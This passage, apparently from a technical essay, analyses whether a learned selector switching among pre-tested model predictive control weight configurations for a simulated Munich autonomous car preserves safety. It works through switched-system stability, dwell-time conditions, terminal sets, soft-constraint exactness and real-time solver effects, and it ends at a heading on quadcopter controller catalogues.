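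But one trial per pair would not be enough, because the effect of a switch depends on the car's speed, position and existing error. A switch that has no effect on a straight may matter halfway through a bend. Trying all 650 switches at each of the 68 switching times on the Monteblanco run would take 44,200 trials. If each trial followed the car for ten seconds after the switch, the trials would total about five days of simulated driving, less than a fifth of what the training run appears to have used.

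The training run was a much larger test of switching than the evaluation. If its 1.5 million selections had been spread evenly over the 650 pairs, each pair would have occurred about 2,300 times, from many different starting positions. The actual spread was uneven because PPO increasingly repeats the choices that work, but the early part of training must have included a wide variety of poor sequences. The paper doesn't report the number of optimiser failures, the constraint violations or the largest lateral deviation from that period, which would be much better evidence about switching than the untrained lap.

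### Searching for the worst sequence

Testing a random network is also unlikely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the car leaves the track only if the selector makes three particular choices in a row before a certain bend. A selector that chose uniformly at random would do this about once in 17,576 laps, so a hundred clean laps would be almost certain even if the danger existed. An untrained network with fixed outputs is even less useful, because it makes the same choices on every identical lap. If those choices don't include the dangerous sequence, running more laps will never reveal the failure.

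The preview also makes abrupt switching less likely. Each 3.04-second preview overlaps the next by 1.44 seconds, so on a steady stretch of road the network receives similar inputs several times in a row and tends to choose the same configuration. Switching theory has examples of two stable systems that become unstable when alternated at particular moments. A selector that mostly stays with one configuration hardly tests for this instability.

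A more informative test would train a selector to make the car drive as unsafely as possible. Researchers could use the same network, simulator and algorithm, with a reward that rises with lateral deviation, use of the slack and optimiser failures. Training would presumably take about three hours again, and other researchers could run it because the group has published its code as TUM-CONTROL. If the selector pushed the car off the track, the inheritance claim would be false for that catalogue. If many attempts from different initial networks failed to do so, the claim would be better supported, although a more capable search might still succeed.

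## Why switching between safe controllers can be unsafe

The switching premise is a special case of an old problem in control theory. A switched system follows one of several equations of motion at a time, and a rule decides which one. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox, whose speed responds to the throttle differently in each gear. An MPC with a catalogue is also a switched system, in which the configurations correspond to the gears and the selector to the driver.

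*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) distinguishes stability under arbitrary switching sequences from stability under certain useful classes of sequences. The inheritance claim concerns arbitrary sequences, and two very simple controllers can show how such a sequence can be unsafe.

### Two good controllers that fail together

Let e be a car's lateral offset from its line, and suppose that the controller sets the lateral acceleration u directly, so that e″ = u. Engineers call this a double integrator, because acceleration adds up to speed and speed adds up to offset. The controller minimises the sum over all future time of q e² + r u², where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort. The optimal feedback is

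u = −k e − √(2k) e′, with k = √(q/r)

Every positive k gives a controller that is stable and well damped when used on its own. A car that starts at rest off its line returns to it, overshoots by about 4 per cent of the original offset and settles. Changing k changes only how fast the car goes through this motion, which is ten times as fast with k = 100 as with k = 1.

Suppose the car starts at rest, one metre from its line, and uses k = 100 for 0.11 seconds. It is then 0.65 metres from the line and moving towards it at 4.56 metres per second, almost its highest speed in this manoeuvre. The k = 100 controller would have gone on to brake at up to 21 metres per second squared. If k = 1 takes over instead, the braking never exceeds 5.8 metres per second squared, and the car crosses the line and stops 1.68 metres past it, 1.27 seconds after the switch.

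It is now at rest again, but further from its line than at the start. Repeating the same two steps multiplies the offset by 1.68 again. After five rounds, which take just under seven seconds, the formula gives an offset of more than 13 metres.

The rule that makes the car diverge is roughly to correct firmly when the car is off its line and hardly moving, then steer gently once it is on its way back. This sounds like sensible advice, so someone could choose the sequence without meaning harm. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) compares the problem to a doctor changing a patient's treatment before the body has had time to respond to the last one.

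### Why separate Lyapunov functions do not combine

Each of these controllers has its own Lyapunov function, which keeps falling while that controller runs. A natural choice is the cost that the controller would still accumulate if it ran forever from the present state. With r set to 1, this is

V_k = k√(2k) e² + 2k e e′ + √(2k) e′²

While controller k is active, V_k decays exponentially at the rate √(2k). This proves that each controller is stable alone. In the diverging sequence, the two functions take these values:

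| | Start | After 0.11 s with k = 100 | After a further 1.27 s with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (m) | 1 | 0.65 | −1.68 |
| Lateral speed (m/s) | 0 | −4.56 | 0 |
| V₁₀₀ | 1,414 | 298 | 4,002 |
| V₁ | 1.41 | 24.1 | 4.00 |

Both proofs remain correct. V₁₀₀ falls by almost four fifths while k = 100 is active, and V₁ falls by more than four fifths while k = 1 is active. But while the other controller is active, each function rises by more than it fell.

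One function can fall while the other rises because they weight offset and speed differently. In V₁₀₀, an offset of one metre counts as much as a speed of ten metres per second, so the first controller reduces V₁₀₀ by exchanging offset for speed. In V₁, one metre counts only as much as one metre per second, so the same exchange causes a large increase in V₁.

Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, found a condition under which separate functions do suffice. Each time a controller is switched back on, its function must be lower than when that controller was last switched off. The function may rise in between. If the condition holds at every switch, a small initial error stays small, though it may not disappear. The diverging sequence breaks the condition because V₁₀₀ is 298 when the k = 100 controller is switched off and 4,002 when it is switched back on.

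Branicky's condition depends on the path the car takes. An engineer can check it for a known sequence of switches, or have software block any switch that would violate it. Without such a restriction, a selector may violate the condition whether or not it has been trained.

### One function for every controller

The simplest remedy is a common Lyapunov function, one that decreases whichever controller is active. The selector can then switch to any controller at any time without harm, because switching doesn't change the function's value and the next controller continues to reduce it.

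Shorten and colleagues report a theorem that a switched linear system is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching if and only if its controllers have a common Lyapunov function. A designer who believes that a linear system is stable under every switching sequence must therefore accept that such a function exists, even if nobody has found it.

Engineers usually look for a quadratic one, a weighted sum of squares and products like V_k. A simple test settles whether one exists for the two controllers here. Written as a matrix acting on offset and speed, controller k is

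A_k = [ 0, 1 ; −k, −√(2k) ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Two such matrices differ only in the second row. For stable pairs of this kind, a common quadratic function exists if and only if the product of the matrices has no negative real eigenvalue, an eigenvalue being the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it leaves on the same line. For gains k₁ and k₂, the product has determinant k₁k₂ and trace −(√k₁ − √k₂)². Its eigenvalues are real and negative when

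(√k₁ − √k₂)² ≥ 2√(k₁k₂)

which means that the larger gain is at least (2 + √3)², or about 13.9, times the smaller. For k = 1 and k = 100, the eigenvalues are about −1.25 and −79.7, so no common quadratic function exists. Since k is the square root of the ratio of the cost weights, a factor of 13.9 between the gains means a factor of about 194 between those ratios.

The lack of a quadratic function does not prove that switching is dangerous, because a common function may have another shape. For this family of controllers, one can calculate the worst sequence directly by always using the gain that pushes the state further outwards. If s is the square root of the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller, each swing from one side of the line to the other multiplies the offset by

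s · exp( −2 arctan( (s + 1)/(s − 1) ) )

This exceeds 1 only when the gains differ by a factor of more than about 42.5. With k = 1 and k = 30, there is no common quadratic function, but even the worst sequence reduces the offset by about a fifth at each swing. With k = 1 and k = 100, the worst sequence multiplies the offset by 1.70 at each swing, so the simple sequence above is close to the worst.

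A real catalogue needs one function that works for all its configurations. If linear models describe the configurations well enough, a computer can search for a single matrix that satisfies one inequality per configuration, and the same kind of calculation can prove that no such matrix exists. The catalogue here would need only 26 inequalities, but Shorten and colleagues warn that this method works poorly for very large collections and does not apply directly to infinite ones, such as the controllers that a policy can produce by outputting continuous weights.

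There is no general test beyond quadratic functions. For discrete-time systems, no algorithm can always decide whether the worst growth factor per step of a set of matrices is at most 1, even for a set of two. Finding a dangerous selector is easier, because repeating sequences of matrices can come arbitrarily close to the worst growth factor. An adversarial search of the kind suggested for the Munich catalogue could therefore start with short cycles of configurations.

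### Holding each choice long enough

If no common function is available, the designer can restrict when the selector may switch. The minimum time for which a configuration stays active is its dwell time. Suppose that every controller, running alone, satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ e^(−λt) ‖x(0)‖

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the state, measured the same way for all controllers. The decay rate λ describes how fast errors shrink in the long run. The overshoot factor κ, which is at least 1, allows for errors to grow before they shrink.

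If the selector holds each choice for a time τ, the state at the next switch is at most κe^(−λτ) times its size at the last one. The state therefore shrinks from switch to switch if

κ e^(−λτ) < 1, or equivalently τ > ln κ / λ

This argument does not depend on the order of the choices, so it covers a random or hostile selector as well as a trained one. Rapid switching is dangerous because each switch may cause a new overshoot by the factor κ, and the next switch may come before the decay has offset it.

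The size of the state in the example is √(e² + e′²), with e in metres and e′ in metres per second. For k = 1, κ is 2.41 and λ is 0.707 per second, which gives a minimum hold of 1.25 seconds. For k = 100, κ is 14.2 and λ is 7.07 per second, which gives 0.38 seconds. A hold of 1.6 seconds satisfies both. After 1.6 seconds, k = 1 has reduced the state to at most 73 per cent of its initial size, and k = 100 has reduced it to less than 0.02 per cent. The pair that diverged under badly timed switching is therefore stable when the policy chooses every 1.6 seconds, whichever controller it chooses each time.

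The bound can require longer holds than necessary. Using the larger κ and the smaller λ for both controllers raises the minimum hold to 3.75 seconds, although 1.6 seconds is long enough. In the diverging sequence, holding k = 100 for 0.3 seconds instead of 0.11 would make the car stop 0.63 metres past the line rather than 1.68.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, prove a version for nonlinear systems that move in discrete steps and face disturbances of size at most W. Their controllers share an overshoot factor κ and a factor ρ by which the error shrinks per step. If the dwell time τ, counted in steps, exceeds ln κ / ln(1/ρ), then for any sequence of requested controllers

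‖x_t‖ ≤ κ‖x₀‖ + ( κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1 ) βW

where β describes how strongly disturbances affect the state. The formula shows why stability alone isn't enough for a car in a lane. When κρ^τ is 0.5, the fraction equals 2κ, but when it is 0.95, the fraction equals 20κ. A dwell time just above the minimum keeps the state bounded in theory, while the bound may be much wider than the road.

If a selector sometimes holds a choice for longer than the minimum time T, the proof must cover those longer holds too. Branicky notes that any hold of at least T splits into pieces that each last between T and 2T, so it is enough to show that every controller shrinks the state over all of those durations.

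### Slow on average

Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, credits Morse with formulating the notion of dwell time in 1996. Three years later, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that occasional fast switches do no lasting harm if switching is slow on average. They require the number of switches in any period of length T to be at most

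N₀ + T/τ_a

where τ_a is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for bursts. With τ_a at 1.6 seconds and N₀ at 5, a selector may switch at most 15 times in 16 seconds, and some of those switches may come close together.

The reasoning uses a separate Lyapunov function for each controller. Suppose that no function is ever more than μ times any other at the same state, and that each decays at a rate of at least 2λ while its controller is active. Then each switch multiplies the energy by at most μ. Over a period T, the energy changes by a factor of at most

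μ^(N₀) · exp( (ln μ/τ_a − 2λ) T )

which tends to zero if τ_a > ln μ/(2λ). In the example, dividing V₁₀₀ by 100 makes the two functions as similar as scaling can make them. Then μ is about 18.1, and the slower controller has 2λ = 1.41, so an average dwell time above 2.05 seconds is enough.

Hespanha and Morse prove that some finite τ_a always works for stable linear controllers if the set of controllers is closed and bounded and they share a stability margin. The set may be infinite, so the result could also cover a policy that outputs continuous weights, if every allowed combination of weights gives a stable controller. For nonlinear systems, the theorem assumes that suitable functions and a finite μ exist, which may not be true.

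A dwell time that is long enough as a strict minimum may be too short as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give an example in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. So if a designer proves a system safe with a strict minimum of 1.6 seconds and later lets the selector switch early in emergencies, the designer needs a new proof.

A fixed waiting time forces the car to keep a poor choice until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse point out that in some nonlinear systems the state can grow without limit before then. They therefore analyse a rule with no fixed waiting time, which switches only when another controller's error score is better than the active one's by a set proportion. This margin, called hysteresis, can also make switching slow on average.

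### The 1.6 seconds in the Munich design

In the double-integrator example, switching between the two controllers can make the system diverge. Holding each controller for 1.6 seconds, the interval the Munich selector uses, prevents this. The hold does not change how stable each controller is on its own, so the safety under switching comes from the holding time.

If the Munich controller's untrained selector is as harmless as the published run suggests, its slow rate of selection may similarly be an important reason. But the 2024 paper derives safety from the catalogue alone. Its argument would apply equally to a selector that chose a new configuration every 0.02 seconds, and the example shows that with switching that fast, controllers that are each safe on their own can be unsafe in sequence.

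The example does not show that the simulated Volkswagen would leave its lane. It is linear and unconstrained, and its two gains are deliberately far apart, with weight ratios of 1 and 10,000. At an offset of one metre, k = 100 requires a lateral acceleration of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times what road tyres can deliver. If the offset starts at one centimetre, the required acceleration is realistic at first, but the offset passes ten centimetres after about seven seconds. Beyond that, the tyres could no longer deliver the acceleration the formula requires, and the growth might stop or get worse. An MPC also replans over a finite horizon under constraints, so its feedback is not a fixed k.

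Whether a holding time is long enough depends on how quickly the slower controllers recover, so 1.6 seconds is not safe for every catalogue. One example is the pair k = 0.5 and k = 0.005, which is the same pair slowed down by a factor of about 14. If a selector repeatedly uses k = 0.5 for one interval of 1.6 seconds and k = 0.005 for the next eleven, the offset grows by a factor of about 1.69 every 19.2 seconds. A controller as slow as k = 0.005 would be very unlikely to pass the Munich search on racing lines, so the real catalogue probably doesn't contain such a pair.

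To argue that 1.6 seconds is a long enough dwell time, the Munich group would need values of κ and λ for all 26 configurations. A configuration with κ = 5 would have to halve its errors about every 0.7 seconds once the decay sets in, and one with κ = 10 about every 0.5 seconds. The group could estimate these values in its simulator by starting the car with errors in position, heading and speed, running each configuration alone, and recording how far the error grows and how fast it then decays. The result would be only as accurate as the simulator, since Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues note that computing a suitable dwell time typically requires full knowledge of the system's dynamics.

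## What changing the cost weights does to a predictive controller's guarantees

Unlike the two double-integrator controllers, an MPC has limits to respect, and it checks a whole plan against them at every step. When the weights are fixed, control theorists can use these checks to prove that the car never breaks its limits and that it settles on its target. Changing the weights invalidates the proof that the car settles, but not the proof that it stays within its limits.

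### The standard proof

Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña (2009), in *Multiobjective model predictive control*, give a compact version for linear models. The controller plans N steps ahead and minimises

J = L(x₀, u₀) + L(x₁, u₁) + … + L(x_N−1, u_N−1) + F(x_N)

where x is the state, u the input, L the cost of one step and F an extra cost on the final state. Every step of the plan has to respect the limits, and the plan has to end inside a terminal set Ω around the target. The designer also needs a simple backup controller, u = Kx, that satisfies two conditions:

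- Invariance: from any state in Ω, the backup controller keeps the system in Ω and uses only permitted inputs.
- Decrease: F(next state) − F(x) + L(x, Kx) ≤ 0 for the backup controller's next state.

The backup controller never has to drive the car. Its role is to show that a plan ending in Ω could always continue.

Suppose the optimiser has found a plan, the controller applies its first input, and the car moves as the model predicted. The rest of that plan, followed by one input from the backup controller, is then a candidate plan for the next step that requires no optimisation. The old part already respected the limits, and the invariance condition ensures that the new last step does too. So the next problem also has a solution, and by the same reasoning so does every later one, a property called recursive feasibility.

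The candidate also costs at least L(x₀, u₀) less than the old plan, because it drops that term and, by the decrease condition, the change at its far end adds no cost. The optimiser's plan is no worse than the candidate, so the optimal cost V falls by at least L(x₀, u₀) at every step, which makes V a Lyapunov function.

The vehicle limits in *A Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with an Uncertainty Propagation Horizon* show why the end of the plan matters. The Munich car may corner at up to 5.866 metres per second squared, so it can take a bend of 60 metres radius at no more than 18.8 metres per second. Above 11 metres per second, it may brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared. Slowing from 37.5 to 18.8 metres per second therefore takes 5.4 seconds and about 150 metres, but the plan reaches only 114 metres ahead. Even if the lane edges are hard limits, an optimiser without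 a terminal set could accept a plan that respects every limit but ends too close to the bend for the car to slow down.

### Weights do not decide whether a plan exists

The argument for recursive feasibility doesn't use the cost. Raising the position weight from 1 to 1,000 changes which plan the optimiser ranks best, but not which plans satisfy the limits. If the limits are hard and all configurations share the same model, horizon, limits and terminal set, then in the nominal model, where the car moves exactly as predicted, the car stays within its limits whatever sequence of configurations the policy selects. The only other requirements are that the first problem has a solution and that the optimiser always returns a permitted plan, even if it isn't the best one.

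The inheritance claim can therefore be proved for constraints. It holds even if the selector is untrained, adversarial, or changes the weights every 0.02 seconds. But the proof doesn't depend on the catalogue or on testing each configuration alone. The designer could replace the catalogue's 26 sets of weights with random positive numbers, and the car would still stay within its limits, though it might drive badly.

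The configurations must share a terminal set, because if each has its own, the rest of the old plan leads into the old set, which may lie partly outside the new one. Müller and Allgöwer (2011), in *Model predictive control of switched nonlinear systems under average dwell-time*, address a more general version of this problem, in which the equations of motion may change along with the cost. They note that the standard argument still works if all the controllers can find a plan from exactly the same states. Otherwise, they restrict where the system may start. Switching can raise the optimal cost to some multiple of its starting value, so they require that every controller can find a plan from every state with a cost up to that level. They warn that the resulting set of starting states may be quite conservative.

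The theorem covers only the constraints the designer has written down. The Munich formulation limits the combined acceleration, the steering angle and the steering rate, but not the distance from the reference. A car could drift three metres from the reference without breaking any of these limits. For the theorem to guarantee that the car stays in its lane, the designer would have to add the lane edges to the constraints and find a terminal set that respects them.

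A nominal controller's guarantees can also fail because of measurement noise, which it doesn't allow for. In a 2023 simulation with fixed cost weights, the group added noise to the measured state, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each position coordinate and 0.8 metres per second in speed. The nominal controller frequently exceeded the acceleration limit, although the limit was a hard constraint, and strayed up to 1.279 metres from its line. A version that allowed for the noise kept within the limit and strayed at most 0.782 metres.

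Zarrouki and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that unsuitable weights make the control problem infeasible. This seems to contradict the argument above, but it can still be true in two ways. Extreme weights can make the calculation so badly scaled that the solver fails to find a plan even though one exists. The weights can also lead a controller without a suitable terminal set to steer the car into a state from which no permitted plan exists. The catalogue is a sensible precaution against the solver failure, and a suitable terminal set would rule out the second problem for any weights.

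### Stability depends on the order of the weights

Suppose the double-integrator car from the switching example has hard lane edges two metres either side of its line, and both controllers become MPCs with a shared terminal set. With suitable terminal costs, they behave near the line exactly as before, so the harmful sequence still makes a small offset grow. Further out, the hard limits force every plan to stop short of the edge, so the car stays in its lane forever but never settles.

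The stability proof fails when the weights change because the Lyapunov function V includes them, so a switch replaces V with another Lyapunov function whose value may be higher. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña warn that, for this reason, switching the weights arbitrarily may cause instability.

One remedy is to switch slowly. Müller and Allgöwer apply the average dwell-time result to MPC, using the optimal costs as Lyapunov functions. Their closed loop is asymptotically stable if every optimization problem has a solution and the average dwell time exceeds ln μ / λ. Here μ bounds the ratio between any two configurations' optimal costs at the same state, and λ is the slowest rate at which the active cost decays.

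When only the weights change, μ is easy to bound. Suppose that no weight in configuration p, including the terminal weights, is more than b times the corresponding weight in configuration q. Then every plan costs at most b times as much under p as under q, and that includes q's best plan. Since p's best plan can't cost more than that,

V_p(x) ≤ b V_q(x)

The largest ratio between corresponding weights of any two configurations in the catalogue can therefore serve as μ. A designer can first reduce this ratio by multiplying all the weights in a configuration by the same positive constant, which doesn't change how the car drives.

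The condition requires the cost to fall by more than a factor of μ during each 1.6-second hold. For quadratic costs, tracking errors shrink by the square root of that factor. If the largest ratio, μ, is 10, the errors must fall to less than a third of their starting size during the hold, and if it is 100, to less than a tenth. The 2024 paper doesn't list the weights in its catalogue, so readers can't work out how much the errors must fall.

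The decay rate λ is harder to find. Müller and Allgöwer look for a value that keeps the cost accruing per second at or above λ times the whole optimal cost. They took the procedure from their work on switching between cost functions for a single system, *Improving performance in model predictive control* (2012). It uses either worst-case estimates or, less conservatively, the cost along a trajectory already known to be feasible. A pessimistic estimate gives a small λ and therefore a long dwell time, possibly much longer than the car needs.

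### Letting the controller refuse a change

Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña's scheme needs no waiting time. They start with several complete cost functions J₀ to J_l and combine them using weights α₀ to α_l, which are not negative and add up to 1. At each step, an outside source may request any mixture. The controller then picks the mixture closest to the request that satisfies

V(x, α) ≤ J_a

where J_a is the cost of the shifted old plan under the mixture used at the previous step. By the standard proof, J_a is no higher than the previous optimal cost. The accepted mixture costs no more than J_a, so the sequence of optimal costs cannot rise even when the weights change. Keeping the old mixture always passes the test, so the controller is never left without an option.

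This closed loop has been proved asymptotically stable whatever weight changes are requested. An untrained selector could therefore make the requests without endangering stability, because the controller would reject any change that failed the test.

For the two double-integrator controllers, without limits and with an infinite horizon, the cost of continuing the old plan is the active controller's V at the present state, so the test compares V₁₀₀ with V₁. If the designer first divides V₁₀₀ by 100, as before, the test rejects the switch to k = 1 in the harmful sequence, which happens after 0.11 seconds, when V₁₀₀/100 is about 3 and V₁ is about 24. The test would have allowed the switch at the start, with the car at rest, because V₁ was then only a tenth of V₁₀₀/100.

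Without the division by 100, the car would be stable, but the selector would lose most of its influence. The test would compare 24 with 298 and allow a switch to k = 1. It would then never allow a full return to k = 100, because V₁₀₀ is at least 5.5 times V₁ in every state.

The scheme also requires the same backup controller to satisfy the decrease condition for every cost function, which Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña call their most restrictive assumption. For a linear model with quadratic costs, the designer can meet this requirement by choosing any K that stabilises the model and defining each F_i as the cost, under objective i, of using K for ever. Each F_i then meets the decrease condition exactly. But K can't be the best controller for all the objectives, so some of the terminal costs will overstate the cost the car incurs after the end of the plan, and this distorts the choice of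 plan.

Each objective also has to penalise every kind of deviation by itself. Squared position error and squared speed error therefore couldn't be separate objectives, but each of the 26 configurations could be. The proof still works if the controller has to pick a single configuration instead of a mixture, because keeping the current one is always allowed.

Such a test would require the Munich controller to solve one extra optimisation at each switching time. There would easily be time for this, because the group's nominal MPC took 1.05 milliseconds on average to solve on an ordinary laptop, and 2.15 at most, while a new solution is due only every 20 milliseconds. The proof doesn't apply to the Munich controller, though, because Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña assume a linear model, and the Munich car has nonlinear tyres.

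Other work adds options but does not remove these conditions. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña point to a 2008 scheme by Magni, Scattolini and Tanelli that switches among a discrete set of cost functions depending on the state, under stability constraints. The discrete set makes this scheme closer in form to a catalogue. In *Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Stabilizing Cost Criteria*, Grüne and Stieler establish convergence and upper bounds on how badly the closed loop can perform on each objective.

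*Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (2024) separates stabilisation from the cost by adding a constraint that a chosen function of the state must decrease on average, rather than at every step. For linear control systems, the designer can construct this constraint without knowing the cost function, which suggests that a selector could change the cost weights without affecting the constraint.

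*A Model Predictive Control Scheme with Additional Performance Index for Transient Behavior* proves a more limited result. A stabilising MPC still converges when the designer adds a term to its running cost, provided the term's integral over all future time is finite. Special weights that fade out after a manoeuvre could meet that condition, but a selector that keeps changing the weights for the whole drive is not guaranteed to.

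### The end of the plan in the Munich controller

The general problem in the group's 2023 paper on stochastic MPC includes constraints on the final state. But for the car, the paper specifies only the limits on acceleration and steering. It names no invariant set or backup controller. Applying the acceleration limit at the last instant of the plan would not make up for this, as the example of the 60-metre bend shows.

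The terminal cost, which uses the same weights on position, heading and speed as the running cost, does not satisfy the decrease condition. In continuous time, this condition requires the terminal cost to fall at least as fast as the running cost accumulates. Suppose a car is 10 centimetres to the side of a straight reference, parallel to it and at the right speed. The offset can't begin to shrink until the car has turned. At that instant the terminal cost isn't changing but the running cost is positive, so no backup controller can satisfy the condition. Any terminal set around the reference contains states like this one.

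The running cost penalises all steering movement, including the movement that a bend requires. With the weights published in 2023 (2.8 for position and 101.4 for steering rate), turning the front wheels at 0.1 radians per second adds as much to the running cost as being 60 centimetres off the line. The running cost therefore stays above zero even when the car follows its reference perfectly into a bend, so the optimal cost can't simply decay to zero as the theorems require. The running cost also leaves out yaw rate, sideways speed and steering angle, so a car that is momentarily in the right place with its wheels turned the wrong way can incur no running cost.

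The standard stability proof doesn't apply to the Munich controller even when the weights stay constant, so the selector can't inherit that guarantee. The controller may still be stable. Other proofs require a long enough horizon instead of terminal conditions, and the simulated car tracked its line well under several fixed sets of weights.

### When a soft limit acts like a hard one

The 2024 controller has soft limits, and its slack penalties L₁ and L₂ change with the configuration. Whether the limits still hold therefore depends on those penalties and the other weights.

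A one-step example shows how. Suppose that tracking alone would call for a lateral acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and the limit is 6. The optimiser minimises

½ q (u − 8)² + L₁ s + L₂ s², with u ≤ 6 + s and s ≥ 0

where u is the acceleration and s the slack. At the limit, each further unit of acceleration would reduce the tracking cost at a rate of 2q. If L₁ is at least 2q, exceeding the limit never pays, and the soft problem has the same answer as the hard one. Engineers call such a penalty exact. If L₁ is smaller, the slack is

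s = (2q − L₁) / (q + 2L₂)

| Tracking weight q | L₁ | L₂ | Acceleration chosen (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 7.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 6.00 |

A purely quadratic penalty is never exact, however large it is, because the first small violation adds almost nothing to the objective. Exactness requires a linear penalty, and how large it must be depends on the tracking weight q. In the top two rows, L₁ = 3 is exact with one tracking weight and far too small with another. A selector that changes q can therefore make the controller violate a limit it previously kept.

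The rate 2q is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is how fast the lowest possible cost falls as the limit is relaxed. A linear penalty is exact when its rate is at least as large as this multiplier. The multiplier depends on the state as well as the weights. If the car were further off its line and tracking required 12 metres per second squared, the multiplier would be 6q, and a penalty rate of 2q would no longer be enough.

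This matters when one configuration hands the car over to another. The offline search rejected any configuration whose run used the slack, so each one that passed respected the limits in the situations it met, either because its penalty was large enough there or because the limits never came into play. Another configuration may hand it the car with a larger error, where the multiplier is higher and its penalty may be too small.

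A designer could make the limits behave as hard limits by setting a single L₁, which the selector cannot change, above the highest multiplier across all configurations and all states the car may reach. In a nonlinear problem, this would cover only the local solution that the solver finds. A very large penalty can also make the optimisation numerically difficult.

Softening also changes what feasibility means. If every limit on the state has unlimited slack, the problem always has a solution, even for a car already far over its acceleration limit. Recursive feasibility then holds trivially and offers no protection, so a run without solver failures wouldn't show that the car stayed within its limits.

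### A solver that stops early

The proofs assume that the optimiser returns a plan that satisfies the actual constraints. The 2023 controllers use a faster method called the real-time iteration. At each control step, the controller replaces the nonlinear problem with a simpler approximation around the previous plan, solves it once instead of repeating the process until the plan stops changing, and applies the first input. The next control step starts from the new plan and a fresh measurement.

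The proof can survive stopping the solver early because it doesn't require the optimal plan. Recursive feasibility needs only a plan that respects the limits, and the fall in cost needs only a plan whose cost is no higher than that of the shifted old plan. A solver could therefore stop at any time if it checked both properties and kept the shifted plan whenever the new one failed. However, a single iteration satisfies only approximate constraints. The real constraints are curved, so a plan can satisfy the approximation and still slightly exceed a real limit.

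Changing the weights makes the approximation worse for a while. The real-time iteration works well because consecutive problems are nearly the same, so the old plan is a good starting point. When the selector changes the configuration, the old plan may be far from the new optimum. In the Munich design, the solver then has 80 control steps to approach the new optimum before the next change, which is probably ample. It would not have that time if the selector changed the weights at every control step. Since one solution took at most 2.15 milliseconds, the solver could also run several iterations immediately after each switch.

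The Munich timing creates a smaller difficulty. The standard proof shifts the old plan forward by one whole planning step, but the controller replans four times per step. After a quarter of a step, the old plan's inputs change at times that don't match the new grid, so the optimiser can't choose exactly the shifted plan. A proof for the actual controller would have to allow for this.

### Learning the weights through the solver

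In another of the Munich group's 2026 controllers, from *Differentiable Weights-Varying Nonlinear MPC via Gradient-based Policy Learning*, a small neural network takes the road ahead as input and outputs the cost weights directly, without a catalogue. Training combines the solver's sensitivities, which describe how the optimal plan would change if each weight changed slightly, with the plan's effect on a score for the whole task. This gives the direction in which to adjust the network, which reinforcement learning has to estimate by trial and error.

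Training the policy took 101 seconds and 36,778 samples, compared with 3,885 seconds and a million samples for the reinforcement-learning version. Bayesian optimisation of a single fixed set of weights took 1,071 seconds. On the simulated Monza circuit, the new controller outperformed fixed weights and was competitive with other methods that vary them. The policy also worked without retraining on Laguna Seca, a track it had not trained on, with an added mismatch between the model and the simulated car. A short period of further learning while driving improved it.

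A network that keeps learning while the car drives needs safeguards that work for any cost weights it produces. The design keeps the weights positive, because a negative weight would reward errors. It returns to the last feasible weights if new ones fail. It also clips each update to limit its size, though many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

Returning to earlier weights helps with only some failures. If the solver failed because the new weights scaled the problem badly, the old ones may well work. But if no permitted plan exists from the car's present state, the old weights can't produce one either, because the weights don't affect which plans are permitted. By then the car may also be in a state it would not have reached under the old weights. The group leaves a rigorous analysis of stability and feasibility to future work.

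## Designs in which any selection is provably safe

The Munich group tested its configurations one at a time, so it has no proof that switching between them is safe. A designer can supply such a proof by choosing controllers that share a safety certificate, enforcing a wait between switches, keeping a proven controller as a backup, or checking every choice before it takes effect. If its assumptions are met, the proof then holds even when the selector is untrained or hostile.

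### Actions that all lower the same function

This idea predates the Munich catalogue by more than twenty years. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) designed controllers so that a learning agent could switch among them under any policy and remain safe. They treat the agent as a black box that may be learning, choosing at random or running a policy from earlier training. An untrained agent therefore inherits safety from the controllers, provided they are designed to be safe under any switching.

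The condition uses a target set T and a function L that is positive everywhere outside T. From every state outside T, every available action must either take the system into T or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. The system then reaches T within L(s₀)/Δ steps, rounded up, where s₀ is the starting state. For example, if L starts at 10 and Δ is 0.5, the system must enter T within 20 steps, because 20 steps without entering T would bring L to zero or below, and L is positive outside T. L never exceeds its starting value on the way to T, so the whole journey is safe if all states with L ≤ L(s₀) are safe.

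Random disturbances often make it unrealistic to require L to decrease at every step. For these cases, Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result, which assumes that L has an upper bound. If the agent always has at least probability q of choosing an action that has at least probability p of making progress, the system eventually reaches T with probability 1. However, there is no fixed deadline, and L may rise on the way.

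The probability q reintroduces a condition on the agent. If only some actions make progress, an untrained network that always takes its top choice might never choose one that does. The result covers every agent only if all the actions make progress, which makes q equal to 1.

Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable L may be hard to find, and that restricting the agent to actions that lower L may exclude better ones. They intend the method for tasks such as stabilising a system or following a path, and a motion controller's tasks are of this kind.

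### A catalogue of 81 quadcopter controllers

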